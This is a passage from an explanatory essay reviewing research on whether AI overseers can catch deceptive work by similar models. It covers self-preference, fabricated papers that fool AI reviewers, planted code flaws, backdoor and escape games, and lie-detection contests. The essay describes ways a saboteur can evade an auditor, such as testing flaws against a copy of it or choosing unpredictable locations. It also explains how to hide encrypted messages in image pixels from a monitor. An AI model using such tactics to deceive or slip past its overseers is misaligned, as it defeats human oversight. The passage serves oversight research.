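The same rule can make production skill look useful for detection. A detector whose writing improves will write better than more of its rivals, so it will recognise its own work more often without learning anything about forgeries. St. Amand and colleagues found correlations of 0.58 to 0.80, depending on the kind of text, between a model's Arena rating and its accuracy on pairs. The quality rule alone would produce a positive correlation. The gain from better writing would disappear once the forger improved by the same amount.

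### Information in the activations that the answers leave out

A model's activations may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had four small models write one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They ran each model's summaries and the BBC's own back through that model, averaged its activations over each summary and trained a simple classifier on the averages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier separated the two kinds of summary with an AUC of 0.99, even when the model was given the summary without the article and instructions behind it. Under the same condition, the probability that the model assigned to the summary separated them no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.48.

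Ardoin and colleagues compared each model's text only with human text, so their result doesn't show that a model's activations mark text as specifically its own. The classifier may have learned to recognise machine writing in general, or the BBC's house style. Skill at writing made little difference. The classifier did almost as well with a Llama model that has only a billion weights, reaching an AUC just below 0.99.

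Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, directly compared models' activations with their stated answers and included text by other models. They showed Qwen3-8B one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. Its answers were right 39.4 percent of the time on average, worse than guessing. Two other models scored just under 49 percent. Yet Qwen's activations differed clearly between its own texts and those written by people or ChatGPT.

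To use this difference, Zhou and colleagues calculated whether a text's activations fitted known examples of Qwen's writing better than examples of someone else's. They then altered the activations to push Qwen towards the matching answer. Its accuracy rose to an average of 83.25 percent. It was 99.5 percent when the other texts were human but only 65.7 percent when they came from Llama, so the evidence was much weaker for text by a similar model. The improvement also came mostly from the calculation, which learned from labelled examples, and Qwen had not become any better at using its own activations.

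If the information is present in a detector's activations but a plain question doesn't elicit it, the last premise fails even if the detector has no intention to conceal anything. The detector may never have learned to use that information in its answers.

In some circumstances, a model does seem to draw on its earlier activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if Claude Opus 4.1 had answered with it. When asked about the word, the model said it had been an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but added the activation pattern for "bread" at a point before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. It had evidently checked the word against its earlier computation. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

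This way of recognising one's own output doesn't depend on style or quality, so a skilled imitation of the model's style wouldn't necessarily defeat it. But it requires the activations from the original conversation, which a copy of the model in a fresh context lacks, just as Ben lacked Ann's secret seed.

### Justified and unjustified self-preference

A model may be right to prefer its own answers, because they may be better. To separate merit from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers could be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The study counted self-preference as legitimate when the model's own answer was right and the other wrong, and as harmful when the reverse was true.

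Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem over another model's and only one of them was right, its choice was correct about 97 percent of the time. They concluded that better generators are better judges, and that when strong models prefer their own answers, those answers are usually better.

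However, every comparison included the judge's own answer, so a judge could score well without comparing anything. If a judge always picked its own answer, and that answer was right in 95 of 100 cases where only one of the two was correct, its judging accuracy would be 95 percent, and 95 percent of its self-preference would count as legitimate. A worse problem-solver that also always picked its own answer would score lower on both measures. This habit would therefore produce a strong correlation between solving and judging.

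The cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong are more informative, because favouring that answer is then a mistake. When only the other model's answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent on factual questions. Stronger models were generally more likely to make this mistake when their own answer was wrong, but they were wrong less often. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

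Even this doesn't prove favouritism. Somebody who can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely it was to choose its own. Then they replaced its answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and asked again. The measure of unjustified self-preference is the difference:

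$$\text{excess} = P(\text{chooses its own worse answer}) - P(\text{chooses another model's worse answer})$$

Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one 50 percent of the time, and does the same with another model's wrong answer 45 percent of the time. Then only 5 percentage points are due to the answer being its own. The table gives some actual results.

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
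|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48% | −2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 36% | 0 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In summarisation, one of the tasks that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was more likely to choose an inferior summary if another model had written it than if it had written the summary itself. Larger models tended to show some self-preference beyond the control, though the figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is based on only 20 problems.

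The control isn't perfect, because a strong model's mistakes may look more plausible than those of the replacement models, which would make the excess too large. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so this probably isn't the main explanation for the excess.

For someone relying on the judge, why it errs may matter less than how often. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong solution over a right one more than half the time, and the damage is the same whether the cause was favouritism or ignorance. The cause does affect the remedy. Hiding who wrote an answer can only help with favouritism, but if the judge can't tell right from wrong, a judge with different weaknesses might do better. The wrong solutions in these studies were also all honest mistakes. None of the studies measured whether self-preference would lead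 a model to overlook a flaw that another copy of it had deliberately planted.

### Overlooking errors in one's own turn

A model that can correct an error in a user's message may leave the same error uncorrected in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting an error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then letting the model continue. In the simplest example, the error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. A model corrected this and explained the sum when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

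Tsui measured the gap as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of its own errors corrected}}{\text{share of the user's errors corrected}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer after 80 percent of the user's errors but only 28 percent of the errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open non-reasoning models. A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the errors were identical.

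Habit seems a better explanation. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. Tsui also counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training examples. The typical example contained none in ordinary collections and 170 in one collection written by a reasoning model. Models trained on text that rarely shows a writer stopping to correct a mistake may not learn to do it. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 percent.

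The blind spot is not quite a bias in favour of one's own work, because Tsui inserted the errors. The models also weren't asked to check anything. Tsui therefore makes a claim only about where a statement appears in the conversation, not about who wrote it. When models had made errors themselves and left them uncorrected, presenting those errors as someone else's helped much less, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may not have known that anything was wrong with the rest.

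Khullar and colleagues, whose experiment with code patches showed that models judge less accurately just after writing, did ask for a judgment. They also tested what causes the leniency. Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Models were lenient when the work appeared in their own earlier turn and they had really produced it. In 2024, by contrast, swapping labels changed GPT-4's preferences, though in only one of two collections.

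Models were also lenient towards their own dangerous work. In one test, researchers hid instructions in a program's comments that led models to write insecure code. One model, in one setting, was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it appeared as its own earlier work. In another test, models forwarded confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such an action 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just taken the action itself. Ratings shifted in the opposite direction five to ten times less often. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce this leniency.

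Developers could easily miss this problem, because they often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. The reviewer's AUC stayed at 0.99 when another model's patches were placed in its own turn, but it was 0.92 for patches the reviewer had written itself, even when it rated them in its next turn.

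## Fabricated research and sabotaged code

The statistical traces that identify a machine-written essay don't help detect sabotaged code in a team where Claude writes the code, because the sound code is machine-written too. A detector such as Fast-DetectGPT would flag a payment routine whether or not it skipped a permission check, so its AUC for telling sabotaged routines from sound ones would be about 0.5.

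The honest and sabotaged versions of a program also share almost all of their text. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) used GPT-5 to alter research programs so that they no longer did what the accompanying paper described. The average change added 2.4 lines and removed 3.1, while the median program in the collection was about 39,000 tokens long. An altered line might look unusual, but honest programs also contain plenty of unusual lines, so a judge has to work out what the code does to find the flaw.

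The same problem arises when AI systems write research papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes some that run an automated reviewer over their own papers to decide which results to keep. The author and reviewer can then be very similar models, and a fabricated paper differs from a sound one only in substance.

### Papers written to fool AI reviewers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about AI research without running any experiments. GPT-5 invented the data and drew the figures, and each paper used one of five strategies or all five together. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper. They saw only the paper and could not run code.

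Jiang and colleagues set their acceptance thresholds by having the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A cutoff of 7 for the average score came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 percent. Real papers scoring above 6.67, the more lenient threshold, had at least an even chance of having been accepted.

| Strategy | Accepted (strict) | Accepted (lenient) | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
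|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Favourable comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

At the strict threshold, even the weakest strategy did about as well as real submissions, and the strongest did twice as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the widely quoted 82 percent acceptance rate came from AI reviewers, and that no conference accepted papers at that rate.

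Nearly all the integrity concerns came from o3, which flagged 26 to 51 percent of papers, depending on the strategy. The other two reviewers never flagged more than about 8 percent. But o3 still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26 and 52 percent of the papers it had flagged. For some strategies, o4-mini gave such scores to 100 percent of the papers it had flagged, though these were only a handful. The last premise of the argument for "yes" therefore held only in part, because these reviewers reported their suspicions in writing but often left them out of the score, which decided acceptance.

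Jiang and colleagues then tested detection directly on 50 fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. In one version, the models reviewed each paper and said whether it looked fabricated. In the other, they only said whether it looked fabricated. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

| Reviewer and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy | d′ |
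|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and verdict | 82% | 45% | 67% | 1.03 |
| o3, verdict only | 98% | 84% | 57% | 1.06 |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 24% | 12% | 56% | 0.47 |
| o4-mini, verdict only | 64% | 74% | 45% | −0.28 |

When the models also had to write a review, GPT-4.1 flagged nothing, and every paper o4-mini flagged was real. Jiang and colleagues describe detection as barely better than chance, which is fair for two of the models. But o3 separated the papers about as well as the Claude reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study separated good patches from bad ones. Having to write a review changed o3's threshold for flagging papers but barely changed its d′. These values are rough, since each comes from about 100 papers.

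Asking for a verdict on fabrication didn't make the reviews stricter. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57 to 86 percent, but acceptances at the strict threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. Half of these papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

GPT-5 never reviewed the papers it had written, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have caught its own fabrications. It also fabricated results because the researchers told it to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and model calls from two projects by AI agents and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents tended to start with marketable claims and drop them in favour of negative results.

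Later tests of AI reviewers gave mixed results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the models missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. Adding the real figures raised the scores slightly and made the models worse at finding errors. But Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in real papers and found that three frontier models with the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they detected. A poor result from one AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence of how well the best one can do.

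However, the forger in BadScientist never saw a review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, argues that such tests can overestimate reviewers' reliability, because real authors can query an AI reviewer and revise until the paper passes.

### Comparing models as planters and finders of errors

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) lets us compare two models at both inserting errors and finding them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro altered papers accepted at another machine-learning conference so that each paper contained an error undermining one of its main claims. Five models, including these two, then listed up to ten suspect passages per paper. The table shows how often each model's list included the planted error.

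| Finder | Errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors planted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

The three models that planted no errors found an average of 30 percent of Gemini's errors but only 21 percent of GPT-5's, so GPT-5 was better than Gemini at planting errors as well as finding them.

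Two planters are far too few to establish a correlation, and GPT-5's general ability could explain its success in both roles. GPT-5's errors may also have been harder because it filtered them more strictly. Each planter first discarded errors it rated too easy, and GPT-5 discarded 81 percent while Gemini discarded only 16 percent. As a finder, GPT-5 typically listed nine passages per paper and Gemini four. If only the first three passages count, GPT-5's overall lead over Gemini shrinks from 19 percentage points to less than 4. The test also included no unaltered papers, so the false-alarm rates are unknown.

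An earlier step in the study gives the most relevant result for AI systems that check their own copies. Xi and colleagues gave each altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had altered it, and told the copy that the paper contained an error. Gemini's copy missed 1,560 of 2,971 errors (53 percent), and GPT-5's missed 632 of 1,358 (47 percent). These errors had survived a filter for easy ones, so a copy would probably have found a larger share of the full set. Still, the copies missed about half of these errors, even though they had all the original model's general knowledge and lacked only the location of each error.

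### Auditing research code

Finding a flaw in research code can mean comparing two long documents. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked for every important mismatch. GPT-5 had planted 543 of the mismatches. Another 92 were real, and people had reported them on the code-sharing site GitHub or found them while trying to reproduce published results. Real mismatches often have innocent causes, such as a late code change that was never added to the paper.

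| Auditor | Real mismatches found | Mismatches planted by GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 48.6% |

No model found more than 46.7 percent of the real mismatches. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did equally well on these, but GPT-5 did 26 percentage points better on the mismatches it had planted. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did equally well on the real mismatches, and GPT-5 Mini had a smaller advantage on the planted ones. With only 92 real mismatches, we can't be sure that the models in each pair are equally good at finding them, but a 26-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. It supports the third premise, since a model seems to be better at finding flaws that resemble those it would plant.

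This advantage may not survive a saboteur who tries to evade the auditor. GPT-5's instructions were to make small but meaningful changes, and nobody checked whether another copy of GPT-5 could find them. Xi and colleagues did check, and kept only errors that a model inserted and a copy of it then missed. GPT-5 led the next-best finder by 2.6 points on its own errors and 4.7 points on Gemini's, so it had no visible extra advantage on its own. A saboteur who can test flaws on a copy of the auditor can also keep only the ones it misses.

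Planted mismatches were also easier for most other models to find. The eight best auditors found 53 percent of them on average, compared with 40 percent of the real ones. This is partly because the hardest kind to find, code that does something important the paper never mentions, made up about a third of the real mismatches but only 12 percent of the planted ones. The real mismatches weren't sabotage, so the comparison doesn't show whether people hide flaws better than models do.

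GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming, is generally better at writing code than the smaller GPT-5 Mini, but it found far fewer mismatches. It also reported fewer suspected mismatches per paper (2.2 versus 5.3), so it may have been more cautious as well as less able.

False alarms were a smaller problem than missed flaws. Baumgärtner and Gurevych took 20 papers and checked the models' reports that didn't match any known mismatch. Of these, 86 percent of GPT-5's and 94 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct. *Dude* (2026) introduces a newer checker, made of several AI agents, that finds more mismatches and raises fewer false alarms. It still misses some mismatches that show only in how the code behaves, such as a function that silently restricts a number to a certain range.

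### One flaw in two hundred places

Longer inputs made the audits harder, which gives a saboteur a greater advantage when there is more to search. GPT-5 found 78 percent of mismatches when all the relevant code came within roughly the first 32,000 tokens of its input, but only 51 percent when some of it came after about 131,000.

Suppose a program calculates a region's average rainfall from its weather stations, and an error in any of 200 places would change the answer. A saboteur alters one place so that one station counts twice. The saboteur needs only this flaw and knows where it is. An auditor with time to check 40 places at random will look at the right one with probability

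$$\frac{40}{200} = 0.2$$

or one time in five. If the auditor recognises the flaw only 80 percent of the time when looking straight at it, the chance of catching it falls to 16 percent.

Practice at sabotage could help the auditor choose where to check. If experience shows that 60 percent of saboteurs use the same 40 places, checking those raises the chance of finding the flaw from 20 to 60 percent. But a saboteur who can predict the choice will use one of the other 160 places, and the chance falls to zero. A copy of the auditor is well placed to make that prediction. Checking 40 places at random makes no use of the auditor's experience, but it guarantees a 20 percent chance against any saboteur, provided that the auditor recognises the flaw on sight.

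More auditors help only if they look in different places. If five auditors each check 40 of the program's 200 places at random, they will find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Five copies that all choose the same 40 places do no better than one, while five that divide the program between them cover all 200. However, if an auditor wrongly flags 2 percent of sound places, a full search produces about four false alarms along with the one real flaw.

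### Changing the odds

Auditors can also improve detection by getting better evidence instead of searching harder. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two AI systems that carry out research from start to finish. Both tended to select experiments with strong results on the test data, even when earlier results were weak, which makes a method look better than it is. Readers of the finished paper can't see the experiments the system left out. A language model that checked for this and other failures was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when also given the system's logs and code. The newer figures in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* are 53.7 and 81.5 percent.

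An auditor who reruns an experiment can compare its result with the paper's instead of searching for the flaw. If the paper gives the average rainfall as 52 millimetres and the program gives 48, something is wrong, even if the auditor doesn't yet know the cause. This works well against invented results but not against a flaw in the program, because rerunning the program repeats the mistake. To catch that kind of flaw, the auditor needs a second program, written from the paper's description without copying the first.

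Even honest programs will give slightly different results, for example because they treat missing readings differently. Suppose these differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the auditor investigates any gap of more than 2 millimetres. About 5 percent of honest results will cause a false alarm. The auditor will catch a flaw that shifts the average by 4 millimetres about 98 percent of the time, but one that shifts it by 1 millimetre only 16 percent of the time. A saboteur is therefore more likely to escape detection with a smaller flaw, but a smaller flaw also does less damage.

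Zubeldia and colleagues built some checks of this kind into an AI reviewer called SKEPTHICAL. It checks mathematics with computer algebra, checks numbers by running code, and fetches the cited papers. On astrophysics papers, it detected citation errors far more often than any other system they tested. On machine-learning papers, it was no better than the best single model, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

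Rerunning code can miss a flaw that takes effect only in rare conditions. A mathematical proof about the code can cover every possible input. For the rainfall program, somebody might prove that every station counts exactly once, and a proof-checking program could confirm each step. That would rule out the saboteur's flaw without anyone having to look for it.

The proof also narrows the search for other flaws. Suppose a flaw in any of 150 places would break the proven property. The saboteur then has to use one of the other 50, and an auditor who checks 40 of those will look at the right one 80 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent. But the proof doesn't show that the program converts inches to millimetres correctly unless somebody included that in the property. A badly chosen property can mislead an auditor, just as the faulty trial plate misled the jury in 1710.

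## What this means for AI systems that check other AI systems

Many plans for supervising AI rely on an *overseer*, an AI system that checks another's work or conduct. The hope is that an overseer as capable as the system it checks will detect that system's fakes because it could have made them itself.

The hope that an equally capable AI overseer will catch deceptive artifacts depends on all four premises of the argument for "yes". Equal ability makes it likely that the overseer knows how to make the same kinds of fakes as the AI it checks. But the overseer must also be able to use that knowledge to detect fakes, encounter fakes similar to those it would make, and report what it finds.

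### Copying a novel is easier than catching the copy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that an overseer can be smarter than the system it checks and still fail. This is the *informed oversight* problem, which Taylor et al. (2016) explain using his example of plagiarism. If a developer trains a system to write original novels, the system could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Anyone comparing the two books would notice the copying, but they would first have to find the original.

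An AI system can plagiarise by copying one novel from a library of a million, but an overseer that takes a minute to compare two novels could need almost two years to find the source. An overseer that learned from the same novels might recognise the plot, which is an advantage of using a similar model. Otherwise, the overseer could shorten the search by knowing which books the system had consulted, but not by being skilled at plagiarism itself. It therefore needs information about how the system produced its work as well as the work itself.

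In another example from Taylor et al., which they consider less realistic, being as skilled as the system it checks doesn't help the checker at all. System A makes pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't using them to send messages to system C. A computer stores each pixel's brightness as a binary number, and changing the last digit might turn 120 into 121, a difference nobody would see. In a picture with no hidden message, these last digits are random. A can encrypt a message with C's public key, so that it also looks random, and put it in the last digits.

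B knows the public key too, so it could hide a message in the same way, but only C has the private key needed to read one. However intelligent B is, it can't tell pictures with messages from pictures without them, so its AUC is 0.5. B could still block the messages by replacing the last digits of every picture with random ones. Like an assay, this works even if B knows nothing about the forger's methods.

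### Knowing that an answer is flawed and saying why

An overseer may also detect that something is wrong without telling anyone what it is. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three skills: writing an answer (*generation*), telling whether it has flaws (*discrimination*) and describing a flaw (*critique*). The OpenAI researchers trained the same model to do all three with text summaries, so the critic should know whatever the writer knew. They hoped that "an equally smart critique model" could help people notice flaws in a model's work.

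In one example, the last line of a story about a quiet king identifies him as Steve from the video game Minecraft, but a summary set the story in a medieval kingdom. A model that only labels this summary as flawed is discriminating, while one that points out the missing video game is giving a critique. The critique is more useful to somebody who hasn't read the story.

To compare the skills, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers and then choose one. For discrimination, it chose the answer it rated as less likely to have flaws. For critique, it criticised both answers, and people checked which criticisms were valid and how serious they were. The chosen answer then competed against the first of the two. If the model picks the better answer with probability *a*, its score is

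$$\text{score} = 0.25 + 0.5a$$

The 0.25 comes from the half of cases where the model chooses the first answer, which ties with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 0.75. Suppose a model picks the better answer 80 percent of the time by discrimination and 70 percent by critique. Its scores are 0.65 and 0.60, and the 0.05 gap suggests that it has information about the answers that it leaves out of its critiques.

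Saunders and colleagues found that models did better at discrimination than at critique on summaries, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. They also found a gap on a type of logic puzzle, but models did better at critique on addition and reading comprehension. Even where there is a gap, the model may not have detected a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might be detecting the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be worse.

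Other results were more encouraging. People found it harder to fault the summaries of larger models, but those models were also better at criticising their own work. The researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Readers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques, so they still missed more than half of the flaws with help.

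These models are from 2022, and newer ones write much better critiques, but the distinction still matters when a developer decides what to ask an overseer for. In the BadScientist experiment, AI reviewers described their suspicions in writing but gave the papers high scores anyway. A developer could ask for both a rating and an explanation, and have a person review the cases where the two disagree. A capable overseer may also withhold a flaw that it has found and could explain.

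### Separate ratings for overseers and deceivers

Even if overseers keep improving, the systems they check may improve faster. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play both sides of four games. They gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as a deceiver, much as in Among Us, then compared these with its Arena rating, a measure of general ability.

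| Game | Deceiver's task | More capable deceivers | More capable overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being identified by five villagers | Better | Better, with a steeper rise |
| Debate | Persuade a judge | About the same | Better |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | Better, with a steeper rise | Better |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | About the same | Better |

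The formula used for Among Us calculates the overseer's chance of winning from the gap between the two models' game ratings. Suppose the overseer and the deceiver both have a general rating of 1000, but the overseer's game rating is 1200 and the deceiver's is 1000. The overseer then wins 76 percent of the time. Suppose also that each 100-point increase in general rating adds 20 points to the overseer's game rating and 100 to the deceiver's. The table compares this game with one in which the overseer gains 100 points and the deceiver gains 20.

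| General ratings | Overseer wins if deceivers gain faster | Overseer wins if overseers gain faster |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1000 | 76% | 76% |
| Both 1400 | 33% | 95% |
| Overseer 1000, deceiver 1400 | 24% | 67% |

The two models have equal general ability in the first two rows, yet the overseer's chances fall sharply in one game and rise in the other. A developer therefore can't tell from equal ability whether oversight will work. In the game that favours deceivers, replacing the weak overseer with one as capable as the deceiver raises the overseer's chance of winning only from 24 to 33 percent.

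Backdoor Code is the real game that most resembles an AI reviewing another model's code. A backdoor succeeded only if the program still passed its tests, a chosen input made it give a wrong answer, and the overseer didn't flag it. More capable models won more often because they were better at meeting the first two conditions. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those written by less capable models.

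The deceivers got better at making sabotage that worked, but not at hiding it. That improvement should stop once a model's backdoors nearly always work, so the trend may not continue for much stronger models. Overseers also started with an advantage, since even the strongest deceivers barely exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest overseers. But the scoring could overstate overseers' skill, because an overseer that flagged every program would never lose. The backdoors were also often obvious to people.

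Engels and colleagues used their results to estimate how well a system could oversee one whose general rating was 400 points higher. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which each system that passes inspection helps check a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 90 percent of the time succeed together only 81 percent of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, which makes that figure less impressive.

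These estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line, and they come from models available in early 2025. The researchers also had to tell the models to deceive. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's systems, but a developer can use the same method to measure how quickly each side improves at a particular task before deciding how much to rely on an overseer.

### Choosing an overseer

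A developer can check a model's work with another copy of that model, a different model of similar strength, or a weaker model that the developer has more reason to trust. A copy has the same knowledge and the same gaps as the original. Using a model from another company may not solve this, because different models can make the same mistakes.

To measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, researchers have to allow for chance. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent. The expected agreement is therefore 0.82. A standard measure of similarity is

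$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, *k* is 0.5. In that case, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 55 percent of the time, instead of the 10 percent expected if their errors were unrelated. A reviewer that seems 90 percent reliable may therefore be much less reliable on the questions the writer gets wrong.

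Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The comparison paired only models from different developers, so the similarity isn't just due to companies reusing their own models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found highly correlated errors among larger, more accurate models, even when they had different designs and providers. On one dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time.

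Shared errors can also mislead a judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arose because more accurate models deserve higher grades and also resemble the judges more. After accounting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

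This extends the problem of self-preference to other models, but it doesn't depend on favouritism. A judge that shares the writer's false belief will mark the writer's mistake as correct even if it doesn't know who wrote the answer. However, the results are only correlations, and they come from multiple-choice questions on which the models made unintentional mistakes. A saboteur knows about the flaw it has planted, and another capable model may know enough to recognise it. Shared errors matter for sabotage mainly if the saboteur can find where both models judge poorly.

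#### A small judge for larger models

Weaker overseers did surprisingly well in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest to detect lies by AI models. EleutherAI, an AI research group that took part, describes in its report lie detectors built around Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The detectors judged models with 27 to 120 billion weights, including versions that their developers had trained to lie. The organisers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when it was under no pressure to lie.

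Asking the judge directly gave an average AUC of 0.96 on one of the contest's two validation sets, but only 0.56 on the other, harder set. EleutherAI raised the score on the harder set to 0.88 with the same judge by breaking the task into steps. First, the judge answered the question itself without seeing the suspect's answer. It then rewrote the suspect's reply as a plain list of claims, removing any persona or padding. Finally, it judged twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the options reversed the second time.

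None of these steps involved lying. The judge was also a Qwen model, but on the harder set it did better against the 120-billion-weight Nemotron (0.92) than against the 27-billion-weight Qwen (0.87). Being related to the suspect gave the judge no obvious advantage, though the comparison is rough because the suspects didn't all tell the same lies. A rival team, SAIN Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with a detector trained for the task, which had an average AUC of about 0.95 across both sets, compared with 0.93 for EleutherAI.

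Another experiment by EleutherAI shows how similar knowledge can help an overseer. The researchers found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They then paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma said it didn't know the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, but an overseer couldn't tell which from the wording.

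Three judges nevertheless separated the two groups with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own ability to answer the questions as a guide to Gemma's. Checking only whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question correctly gave an AUC of about 0.82. If the judge can name the author of a famous novel, a larger model that claims it can't is probably lying.

The similarity that makes models share errors can therefore help one detect another's lies. It helps when the overseer has the correct information and can infer that the other model has it too, but hurts when both have learned the same falsehood or neither has enough information to notice a problem. The contest mostly tested the favourable case, since many of the lies concerned facts that a small model could check. EleutherAI doubts that weaker judges will do as well when a stronger model produces new research or misleads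 people by omission.

The evidence on using the suspect model to check itself was also mixed. The contest's self-evaluation baseline had an average AUC of 0.51, close to chance. Qwen 3.5 27B judged its own conversations very well when EleutherAI presented them as another model's, but that approach didn't work for Gemma or Nemotron.

The best choice of overseer depends on the kind of fake it needs to catch. A small model may be enough to catch a false statement about a well-known fact, and a developer may trust it more because it is less capable of complicated deception. But it may not understand a subtle change to a large program, in which case the developer needs a stronger overseer. If the concern is deliberate sabotage, a different strong model is usually safer than a copy of the model being checked, because the saboteur can't practice as accurately against a different model. The developer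 should still measure how much the two models' mistakes overlap, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

### Should developers teach an overseer to deceive?

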